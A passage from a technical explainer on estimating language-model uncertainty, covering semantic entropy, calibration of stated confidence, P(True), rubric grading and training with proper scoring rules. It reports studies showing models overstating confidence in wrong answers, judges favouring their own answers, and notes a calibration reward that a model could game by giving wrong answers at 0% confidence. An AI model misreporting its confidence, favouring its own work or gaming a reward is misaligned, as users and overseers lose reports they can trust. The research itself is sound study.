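5. Compute the entropy of the group probabilities.

Suppose the model writes "Paris" with probability 0.30, "It's Paris" with 0.10 and "Lyon" with 0.10, and a program samples each once. Dividing these probabilities by their total of 0.50 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy of the three texts is 0.95 nats. Grouping the texts by meaning gives Paris 0.8 and Lyon 0.2, for a semantic entropy of 0.50 nats. If the program counts samples instead of using their probabilities, the shares are two-thirds and one-third, and the entropy is 0.64 nats.

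Counting samples is the only option when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as summing the samples' probabilities. Summing also requires care with duplicates. A more probable text tends to appear in more samples, so adding its probability for every copy gives that text too much weight.

The method groups two answers together only if each implies the other, because one answer can be more specific than another. "It launched on 1 October 1998" implies "it launched in 1998", but not the reverse. This strictness can cause mistakes. Asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model gave the full date in some samples and only the year in others. The method put the two forms in separate groups and flagged a right answer as doubtful.

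A long passage contains many claims, and two passages may agree on only some of them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions to which the claim could be the answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of these answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions. This score separated true claims from false ones better than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

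The method is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so they change from sample to sample. Farquhar and colleagues state that it does not help with errors a model makes consistently.

### How well semantic entropy predicts errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, using ten samples per question. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised entropy without grouping and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

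Ten samples form 45 pairs, so grouping can require up to 90 implication tests per question. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) replaces these tests with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. The program embeds each answer once, together with its question, and then groups the answers with a standard clustering algorithm. It chooses the number of groups using a measure of how compact and well separated they are, and uses a threshold to rule out any grouping that contains a loose cluster. Each group is centred on one of the sampled answers, which a developer can read to check what the group contains.

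The table compares AUROC figures from the two studies, all with ten samples per question. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, BioASQ biomedical questions and SVAMP arithmetic word problems.

| Study | Model | Questions | No grouping | Groups by implication | Groups by embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Average of six | Average of five sets | 0.691 | 0.790 | not tested |
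| Raveendran and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.784 | 0.801 |
| Raveendran and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | BioASQ | 0.819 | 0.852 | 0.858 |
| Raveendran and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | SVAMP | 0.841 | 0.878 | 0.868 |
| Raveendran and colleagues | Falcon-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.750 | 0.791 | 0.796 |
| Raveendran and colleagues | Falcon-7B-Instruct | BioASQ | 0.655 | 0.831 | 0.834 |
| Raveendran and colleagues | Falcon-7B-Instruct | SVAMP | 0.732 | 0.698 | 0.694 |

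Most differences between the last two columns are smaller than the reported standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04. Raveendran and colleagues also chose two thresholds for each model and question set to maximize AUROC on labelled answers. This gave the embedding version an advantage, because the original method needs no labels. The embedding version seems to do about as well as the original, without needing implication tests.

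Grouping helped less in this newer comparison. Averaged over all five sets of questions, it raised the AUROC by about 3 points for LLaMA-2-7B and 5 for Falcon, compared with 10 points in Farquhar and colleagues' work. It lowered the AUROC for Falcon on arithmetic problems. Arithmetic answers are mostly numbers, which leaves little variation in wording for grouping to remove.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 uncertainty measures and found an even smaller difference. On TriviaQA, with the small model Qwen3-1.7B answering directly, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.710 for perplexity, 0.694 for mean token entropy and 0.676 for sequence probability. Perplexity needs only one text and ranks texts exactly as length-normalised log-probability does.

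The same four measures all scored below 0.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranging from 0.376 for mean token entropy to 0.473 for sequence probability. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, and its error rate averaged about 98% along the risk-coverage curves, so there were very few correct answers to rank. The figures have standard deviations of 4 to 6 points and are weak evidence of how the measures would perform on mathematics that a model can do. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, sequence probability scored 0.561, mean token entropy 0.552 and perplexity 0.638.

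### When the groups are wrong

The entropy comes out too low if a program merges answers that mean different things, and too high if it separates paraphrases. Farquhar and colleagues mention a medical question where a model sometimes names the right drug target, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. The two answers differ by one letter, so an embedding could easily place them close enough together that the program merges them.

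These mistakes can affect performance more than the choice of formula does. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) keeps semantic entropy but groups answers by factual equivalence. This raised the average AUROC over 18 model-dataset combinations from 0.610 to 0.726. When the evaluators judged the majority answer instead of the greedy one, the AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.761.

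Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how similar answers are instead of sorting them into strict groups. As *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it weights each pair of answers by the number of directions in which one implies the other. "In 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" would get a weight of one, whereas strict grouping treats them as unrelated. The method converts the weights into a similarity matrix and computes its von Neumann entropy, which is the ordinary entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to sum to 1.

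In the comparison over 18 combinations, one version of kernel language entropy had an AUROC of 0.677 with standard implication tests, compared with 0.610 for semantic entropy. Replacing those tests with factual equivalence raised the kernel version's AUROC to 0.756. Softer links between answers therefore made up for some of the grouping mistakes, but better judgements about which answers match still helped.

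### Small samples

Programs usually estimate each answer's probability as its share of the samples and put these shares into the entropy formula. This plug-in estimate is too low on average, because improbable answers are often missing from the samples. If the true probabilities in the ten-sample example were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true entropy would be 0.898 nats, but the estimate from ten samples would average only 0.78 nats. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier study that found this bias in the counting version of semantic entropy.

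Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate species diversity from a small sample, and their corrections work for answers too. The first step is to estimate the missing mass, the total probability of all answers that have not yet appeared. The Good-Turing estimate of it is the number of answers seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. In the example, only C appeared once, so the estimated missing mass m is 0.1.

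Chao and Shen (2003) multiply each observed share by 1 − m to get a reduced probability q. They then divide each term of the entropy by the chance that an answer with that probability would appear at all in N samples:

H = −Σ q log q / (1 − (1 − q)^N)

In the example, this gives 1.06 nats instead of 0.898. The formula fails when every sample gives a different answer, because the estimated missing mass is then 1 and every q is zero.

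SENECA, McCabe and Huang's method, instead estimates the missing mass, m, by testing candidate values. For each value, it reduces the observed shares to total 1 − m and divides m equally among an estimated number of unseen answers. It then uses these probabilities to compute the mass that a sample of size N is expected to miss, and selects the m that matches this result. McCabe and Huang simulated ten draws from each of 72 distributions. SENECA had the lowest average error in every setting with more possible answers than samples.

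A more accurate entropy estimate is not necessarily a better risk signal, because a bias that lowered every question's entropy equally would leave the AUROC unchanged. In tests of wrong-answer detection, a variant of SENECA had the third-highest overall AUROC, and one of the two methods that beat it was also based on entropy.

These corrections don't help when all ten samples agree. No answer has appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing missing mass is zero. SENECA's procedure also settles on zero, so every formula gives an entropy of zero. Yet if the model gave a different answer with probability q, all ten samples would agree with probability (1 − q)^10, which equals 0.05 when q is 0.26. The 95% upper bound on the chance of a different answer is therefore 26%. At that bound, the true entropy would be 0.57 nats with one alternative answer, and more with several. With 40 agreeing samples,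 the bound falls to about 7%.

### Entropy over a long chain of reasoning

Mean token entropy needs no extra samples, but a long chain of reasoning can make it nearly useless. For example, in Bahuguna's study of GPQA Diamond, the token-entropy gate brought no meaningful gain over always voting.

To find out why, Bahuguna separated the token that states the final answer from the rest of the text. The responses averaged about 602 tokens. In 2,560 of them, the mean entropy was 0.2232 nats over all tokens, 0.2237 over all tokens except the answer, and 0.0536 at the answer token. Because the answer is only one token in about 602, it has almost no effect on the average. Even if the model had been evenly split among the four options, with an entropy of 1.386 nats, the average would have risen by only about 0.002. The gate was therefore mostly measuring fluency, meaning how predictable the surrounding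 prose was. Bahuguna did not record how the program drew the 2,560 responses, but the full set of 12,672 shows the same pattern.

One remedy is to measure confidence only at the answer token. Bahuguna computed the answer-token margin, which is the log-probability of the chosen option letter minus that of the next most probable letter. A margin of 10 nats means the chosen letter was about 22,000 times as probable as the next most probable one.

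Across all questions, the margin was modestly related to accuracy. It exceeded 10 nats in 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones, a difference of 5.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). Bahuguna then compared right and wrong samples within each of the 186 questions that had both. The difference was −1.4 points (interval −5.0 to 2.2), so the margin did not detectably help in picking the right sample.

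As with weighted votes, a score can separate easy questions from hard ones without helping to choose among the answers to a single question.

In Bahuguna's data, the model gave nearly all the probability to one option at the final step, even in samples that contradicted the majority answer. On 69 questions set aside for this test, the median margin in those samples was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of several hundred million to one. A likely explanation is that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the option letter. The variation between samples would then come from differences in the reasoning.

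Some evidence supports this. Bahuguna cites Iwase and colleagues (2026), who cut reasoning chains short and had the model regenerate the rest. Correct chains led back to their original answer more often than incorrect ones did, with a within-question AUROC of 0.54 to 0.80. However, Iwase and colleagues used reasoning models, while Bahuguna's margin results come from a single model without extended reasoning.

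Token entropy can still be informative when measured over a shorter stretch of text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, had models write long stories and used another model to find passages that contradicted earlier ones. Mean token entropy in these passages was 12% higher than in the whole text for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 19% higher for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Li and colleagues suggest running a check whenever local entropy passes a threshold. Many harmless passages in a story are also hard to predict, and the difference in averages doesn't show how many of them such a threshold would flag.

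### Token entropy in small models

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports a different failure in models with at most about a billion parameters, which often answer with a single letter or word. Mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of model and test set, and it was equally low for right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate them.

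On one question whose right answer was B, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples at a temperature of 0.7 gave D, A, B, D and C. D had a share of 0.4 and the other three answers had 0.2 each, so the entropy over answers was 1.922 bits. This was above the threshold of 1.343 that Mudgal had set from questions the model answered correctly. The system passed the question to a 3-billion-parameter model, which answered B.

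However, the two measurements can't describe the same distribution. If the first answer's tokens each had a probability above 0.999, as Mudgal reports for these models, five samples from that distribution would almost always have been D. The measurements possibly differ because the samples were longer texts. This method used about 640 tokens per question, enough for five texts at the maximum length of 128, while the single answers used between 2 and 120. The example may therefore show the effect of letting the model write more, as well as that of sampling.

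Passing uncertain questions to a larger model was the best of seven methods in 13 of the 35 combinations, and keeping the small model's first answer was best in 11. SmolLM2-360M's accuracy rose by an average of 26 points with one larger model as the fallback, but by only 3 with another. None of the seven methods sent every question to the larger model, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from choosing which questions to send.

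Each test used only 20 to 50 questions. Some accuracies were far below chance, including 0% for Llama-3.2-1B on a test with two options, which suggests that the program often failed to extract an answer. Some of the measured disagreement could come from these failures. Gemma3-1B, by contrast, gave the same wrong answers in nearly every sample. Its entropy over answers stayed near zero, too low to trigger a call to the larger model, and average accuracy fell by 3 points.

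### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a model answers "Name a prime number below 10" with 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often. The entropy is 1.386 nats, and every answer is right. If the model also gives four different years equally often for an obscure painter's birth, the entropy is the same, but at most one answer is right.

The first case is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data and remains however much the model learns. The second is largely epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more training or a search could reduce. An agent should treat them differently, because a search would help with the painter but not with prime numbers.

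Statisticians can separate the two if they have several plausible versions of a model, each with its own parameters θ. They average the versions' predictions, compute the entropy of that average, and split it:

total entropy = average entropy of each version + remainder

The first term is the aleatoric part. The remainder is the epistemic part, which is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters. It measures how much the versions disagree. The table shows three cases with two versions of a model and two possible answers, A and B.

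| Probability of A, version 1 | Probability of A, version 2 | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The average prediction is 50% for each answer in every row, so the total entropy alone can't distinguish these cases. With a single fixed model, the average over versions is that model's own prediction, so the remainder is always zero and all the entropy counts as aleatoric, including the entropy over the painter's birth year. Drawing more samples or changing the temperature doesn't help, because the parameters stay the same.

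Ou and colleagues describe a deployed model's parameters as one draw from a range of plausible values. To estimate the epistemic part of the model's uncertainty, a developer needs either a probability distribution over the parameters or an ensemble of separately trained models. Training several large models is very expensive, so researchers often vary a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and leave the rest of the model fixed. Both approaches require access to the model's parameters, which users of most commercial models don't have.

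Ou and colleagues also consider the two-part division too coarse for language models. They trace variation to the prompt, the parameters, the token probabilities and the method of choosing tokens. Rewording a prompt, for example, shows how sensitive one model is to its input, not how much plausible models disagree. An ensemble can also miss errors that its models share. If they learned the same false claim from the same data, they will agree on it, and their measured epistemic uncertainty will be zero.

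## Asking the model to score its own answers

Agreement and entropy come from comparing samples with each other. A developer can also show a model one answer and ask how likely it is to be right. The score applies to that one answer, so A and B can get different scores on the same question. The table shows three common ways to get this score.

| Method | What the model receives | What it returns | Access needed |
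|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | The question, one proposed answer, and the options "True" and "False" | The probability of the option "True" | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | The question, with a request for an answer and a number | A number in the text, such as 85 | Text only |
| Rubric | The question, the answer, a list of criteria and any source documents | A grade for each criterion, such as 4 out of 5 | Text only |

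### The probability of "True"

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested P(True) on Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. A program samples an answer from the model, then builds a second prompt with the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The prompt ends just before the choice, and the program reads the probability the model assigns to each option as the next token. P(True) is the probability of True divided by the total for both options. If True has 0.56 and False has 0.14, with the rest on other tokens, P(True) is 0.8.

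Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 examples improved calibration much more than it improved AUROC. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking it to judge one of them also helped on short answers, but less on code and mathematics problems.

Kadavath and colleagues also used multiple-choice tests to study models further trained on human feedback. These models were badly calibrated, but dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two options, this lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86, and 0.90 to 0.71, without changing the AUROC.

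These results are from 2022, and many providers now return few or no token probabilities. In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which avoid this problem. They take a question with fixed options and return a probability for each one without writing any text.

### Stated confidence

Any model that writes text can state its confidence. The prompt in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100. It defines 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options.

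The model generates its score for an answer the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the score can depend on the wording of the prompt and on patterns learned in training, as well as on any information the model has about its own accuracy.

### Rubric grades

A rubric is a list of criteria with a scale for each. A critic might grade an answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy (are the claims correct?), coherence (does the reasoning support the conclusion?) and safety (could acting on the answer cause harm?). It may also list faults, which the agent can use to revise the answer.

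The total score combines grades for several criteria, so four points out of five does not mean a 0.8 probability that the answer is correct. Suppose an answer gives the wrong year for a treaty in clear and harmless prose. A perfect critic would give it 0 for accuracy and 5 each for clarity and safety, which is two-thirds of the points for a wrong answer. A developer can avoid this by using only the accuracy grade as a measure of confidence and letting a low safety grade block an answer by itself.

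In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then graded all the answers on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness. The model that ranked last on average still received 66% of the available points. Answers that were twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher, though some of that may reflect useful extra content.

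Critics also use the same scale differently. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded the same 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. Their grades differed by 0.54 points on average, and by more than one point for about 9% of answers. A cut-off that suits one critic may therefore be too strict or too lenient for another.

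### Turning a grade into a probability

To turn grades into probabilities, a developer needs a set of graded answers already known to be right or wrong. The simplest method is to calculate the fraction of answers at each grade that were right. The table shows an invented example with 100 answers.

| Accuracy grade | Answers | Right | Grade divided by 5 | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
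| 2 | 10 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 26 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 30 | 27 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Under the earlier payoffs (1 if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for abstaining), answering beats abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above 0.75. An agent that read a grade of 4 as a 0.8 chance would answer those questions and lose an average of 0.40 points on each. With the fitted probabilities, it would answer only at grade 5 and gain an average of 0.60 points per answer.

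The fit applies to one critic, one rubric and one kind of question. It is also imprecise when the groups are small. If 27 out of 30 answers graded 5 are right, the 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, so even a grade of 5 might not quite justify answering. The same method works for P(True) and stated confidence.

### How well calibrated stated confidence is

ConfidenceBench measures calibration on 200 private multiple-choice questions. They cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested each of 15 models three times. One volunteer also answered the questions, with internet access and one minute per question.

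The table shows seven of the models and the volunteer. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the Brier score each would have received by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
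| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models were about as well calibrated as the volunteer, and the differences among the top three Brier scores were smaller than the variation between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than giving the same probability for every answer, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Flash-Lite was one of the newer models in the test, so newer models aren't necessarily well calibrated.

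On the questions about unknowable facts, the stronger models' confidence scores were about 25%, but their answers were right far more often. The volunteer got 28% right. One person wrote all the questions, so the models may have picked up cues in the answer options.

Results were less encouraging on longer tasks with documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked leading models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. The models searched the folder with software tools and stated their confidence with each answer. In one condition the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. The table covers answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more.

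| Model | Folder | Answers at 90 or more | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant documents only | 123 of 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All documents | 118 of 123 | 98.4 | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant documents only | 97 of 123 | 94.5 | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | All documents | 81 of 118 | 93.5 | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by 16 to 17 points with both the small folder and the full one. Claude Fable 5 was well calibrated with the small folder and about 5 points overconfident with the full one. Sánchez chose these two because, of the six models, one had the stated confidence that varied least and the other had the stated confidence that varied most usefully, so the other four fall somewhere between them.

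Across all six models, 72% of the answers graded wrong in the full folder had a stated confidence of at least 80. However, the automatic grader had rejected some right answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A provisional correction lowered the share to about 50%, so the uncorrected figures in the table probably overstate the models' overconfidence.

Small models can give nearly the same confidence score to every answer. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), a pre-registered study, tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 general-knowledge questions. On average, the models gave 91.7% of their answers a score of at least 95, but they were right on only 59% to 76% of the questions. Two models never gave a score below 50.

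Cacioli also tried ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This worked less well, because five of the models then answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. The prompt asked them to classify "the answer above" without explanation, so they may have skipped the answer. Both prompts were very short, and all answers came from greedy decoding. A fuller prompt, or averaging the stated numbers over several samples, might give more varied figures.

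A newer model, GPT-6 Sol, did better in *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026), where it had to give a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question. On 172 Spanish medical examination questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.015, but it got all but one right, so high confidence was nearly always justified. On 52 harder diagnostic cases, its accuracy fell to 76.9% and its ECE rose to 0.074.

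Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. Jev, a decision model, had an expected calibration error of 0.010 on the examination questions in English and 0.174 on the diagnostic cases. When its confidence was 0.90 or more, 98.5% of its examination answers were right, compared with 11 of 13 in the diagnostic cases.

A model can also pick an answer from a list when none of the options is right. In 18 further cases, the list left out the correct diagnosis. When Madrid-García and colleagues added "None of the above", GPT-6 Sol never chose it. Four years earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had found that their 52-billion-parameter model also tended to avoid this option.

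### How well stated confidence ranks answers

The AUROC results for stated confidence range from little better than guessing to good.

For Cacioli's seven small models, AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. These figures depended on the few answers with lower confidence, because the rest had nearly the same confidence. An agent could use such scores to set aside only a small share of its answers. Madrid-García and colleagues found a similar range, 0.52 to 0.62, for two other small models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B. GPT-6 Sol reached 0.872 on the diagnostic cases. All 23 answers to which it gave a probability of at least 0.90 were right, which is consistent with a true accuracy as low as 86%.

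Sánchez does not report AUROC, but the counts for each confidence range allow a rough calculation. With the full folder, AUROC is about 0.70 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol, ignoring differences within a range. GPT-6 Sol may have done much better because it is a newer model, because the questions had fixed options, or because it had to give a probability for each option instead of a single number.

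This difference in ranking affects the total payoff. If Claude Fable 5 had given all 118 answers, 95 right and 23 wrong, its total would have been 26. Giving only the 81 answers it scored at 90 or more would have raised the total to 45. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same cut-off would have removed only five answers, four of them wrong, and raised the total from 19 to 30. The other 22 wrong answers would have remained, and refitting the scores of that top group as a whole could not separate them from the 96 right ones.

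ConfidenceBench has no AUROC results either. The best models' Brier scores were well below what a model would get by stating the same confidence every time, so their stated confidence must separate some right answers from wrong ones. Some of that separation may come from recognising types of question. A model that states 95% on arithmetic and 25% on questions about the colour of a kiosk would score well, even if it couldn't tell which of its arithmetic answers were wrong.

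### Training with proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule rewards a model most, on average, for stating its true chance of being right. The Brier score is one. Suppose an answer has probability q of being right and the model states confidence p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on p, so the expected penalty is smallest when p equals q. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, its expected value would be q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is a straight line in p. For any q above 0.5, the model would then do best by stating 100% rather than q.

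A model rewarded only for calibration could earn the best possible reward by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. If its stated confidence equals its probability q of being right, the expected penalty is q(1 − q), which is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. Adding 1 point for each right answer changes the expected reward to q − q(1 − q) = q², which rises with q.

Finlay and colleagues compared several versions of this training on models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. They trained each model on mathematics problems with numerical answers, and the table shows results on 1,000 similar problems. In some versions, the Brier reward compared the model's stated confidence with whether that answer was correct, and in others with the model's success rate over several attempts at the question.

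| Reward during training | ECE, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 7B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.208 | 0.137 | 0.644 | 0.609 |
| Right answers only | 0.211 | 0.162 | 0.502 | 0.528 |
| Also Brier, asked after answering, outcome of this answer | 0.092 | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.807 |
| Also Brier, asked after answering, success rate | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.793 | 0.787 |
| Also Brier, asked before reasoning, success rate | 0.070 | 0.023 | 0.681 | 0.508 |
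| CALIBER (asked both times) | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.806 | 0.797 |

Rewarding only right answers raised accuracy but removed nearly all the ranking information from the stated confidence. All the versions with a Brier reward improved calibration, and those that asked for confidence after the answer also improved ranking. Compared with rewarding only right answers, CALIBER lowered accuracy by 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 points for the larger one. Its advantage in the table may be somewhat overstated, because Finlay and colleagues used these same 1,000 problems to choose which stage of each training run to report.

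The improvement only partly carried over to other subjects. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, both models were right about 5% of the time. CALIBER's ECE there was 0.296 for the 7B model and 0.399 for the 30B model, much better than the 0.789 and 0.942 from rewarding only correct answers. However, an agent that trusted the models' scores for their own answers would still take large risks.

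### Asking before or after reasoning

Two rows of the table differ only in when the model states its confidence. With the success rate as the target, asking the 30B model before it reasoned improved ECE from 0.039 to 0.023 but lowered AUROC from 0.787 to 0.508. On TriviaQA, AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.495.

Some loss is unavoidable because, before it starts to reason, the model has the same information for every attempt at a question, so its confidence can't reflect a mistake in one of them. Its confidence could still be higher for easy questions than for hard ones, so an AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the model stated almost the same confidence for every question. Finlay and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained the earlier estimate together with the other rewards from the start. The success rate is the same for every attempt at a question, so the reward for this estimate varied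 too little for the model to learn much from it. They fixed this in CALIBER by training the earlier estimate alone at first.

Other training methods have produced useful confidence estimates before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues added a small output layer to their 52-billion-parameter model and trained it to predict whether the model could answer a question. On new questions from TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.864 for predicting whether more than half of the model's samples would be right. On another task, predicting the last word of a passage, the AUROC was only 0.606 after training on TriviaQA alone, but 0.853 when the training included examples of that task.

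CALIBER has the model estimate its confidence at both points, training the first estimate to match the success rate and the second to match the outcome of the answer. When Finlay and colleagues swapped these targets, calibration on new subjects was worse in all six comparisons. The reasoning changes the second estimate only slightly. On new subjects, the 7B model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 when it was wrong.

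A confidence estimate made before the model answers can help decide whether to attempt a question or send it to a larger model. The evidence favours asking for the estimate after the model has answered when the decision is whether to release that answer.

### Do models favour their own answers?

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. Ansari and colleagues therefore compare different judges' rankings of the same answer. If seven other models rank an answer 4.0 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it 2.8, the bias is 1.2 places in its own favor.

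All eight models showed such a bias, although they didn't know who had written each answer. The bias averaged 1.22 places out of a possible seven (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). It was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and was 0.97 places for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the alternatives, but the other judges also placed it first overall, so that figure is weak evidence of bias.

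A model that favors its own answers when ranking doesn't always give them higher grades than other judges do. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but graded them 0.75 points lower on the 0-to-5 scale, probably because it graded strictly in general. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded its own answers 0.67 points higher. Fitting a critic's grades to known outcomes would correct for equal strictness or generosity with every answer, but it would not help if the critic missed the same mistakes it makes when writing. Ansari and colleagues could not test for this because they had not finished collecting doctors' assessments of the answers.

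Style is a likely cause of self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed style by having ten models judge sets of story requirements chosen from a shared list, instead of written text. Without labels, the models no longer favored their own sets. They scored a set higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had chosen it. A developer should therefore avoid telling a critic that it wrote the answer.

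In Ansari and colleagues' study, by contrast, naming the models slightly reduced the average bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A model may link itself less readily to its product name than to the word "yours".

Evidence is mixed on whether rubrics reduce a model's bias toward its own answers. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality, and measured how much more often each model chose its own answer than a neutral baseline would predict. Comparing the answers on one criterion at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Ansari and colleagues found almost no difference in bias between ranking with a rubric (1.22 places) and without one (1.26). However, their judges could ignore their rubric grades when ranking the answers, so the rubric constrained them less than in the first study.

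The result from Yang and colleagues depends on the pairs being truly equal. They counted two answers as equal if their average grades from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by no more than 0.25, which is less than the two judges typically differed on a single answer. Human reviewers agreed with this sorting for about 80% of deliberately difficult pairs.

### Using a separate critic

A separate critic isn't grading its own writing, but it may still favour writing that resembles its own. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own company's two models 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answers. If both judges count equally in it, the two published averages imply that a model ranks its own answers about 1.4 places higher than outside judges do, and that the company's other model ranks them about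 1.2 places higher. This rough calculation suggests that using a different model from the same company would remove little of the bias, but Ansari and colleagues warn that their study was not designed to separate the two effects.

On this evidence, a critic from another company is the safer choice. But the studies by Ansari and Yang and their colleagues measure preference between answers and don't show that such a critic finds more errors. A model may also have some advantage in judging itself. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability and found that each was slightly better at predicting which questions it could answer than which ones the other could.

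Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same questions. In Sánchez's test, the average correlation between two models' patterns of right and wrong answers was 0.43 with the original grading and 0.21 after the provisional correction. A critic model that would have made the same mistake is less likely to detect it in another model's answer.

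## Using critique to revise an answer

In the ten-sample example, a critic that scores A, B and C can change which answer the agent returns, but not the answers themselves. If all three are wrong, even a perfect critic can't pick a right one. A developer can instead put the critic's comments into a new prompt and ask the model to rewrite its answer. The result may be an answer D that was in none of the samples. Rewriting can therefore produce a right answer when every sample was wrong, but it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

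When a model uses critique to revise its answer, researchers call it self-correction. Self-correction is intrinsic if the model works only from the question and its own text, and external if the prompt also includes outside information, such as test or search results.

### The generate, criticise and revise loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described a loop in which one model does all the work, using three prompts.

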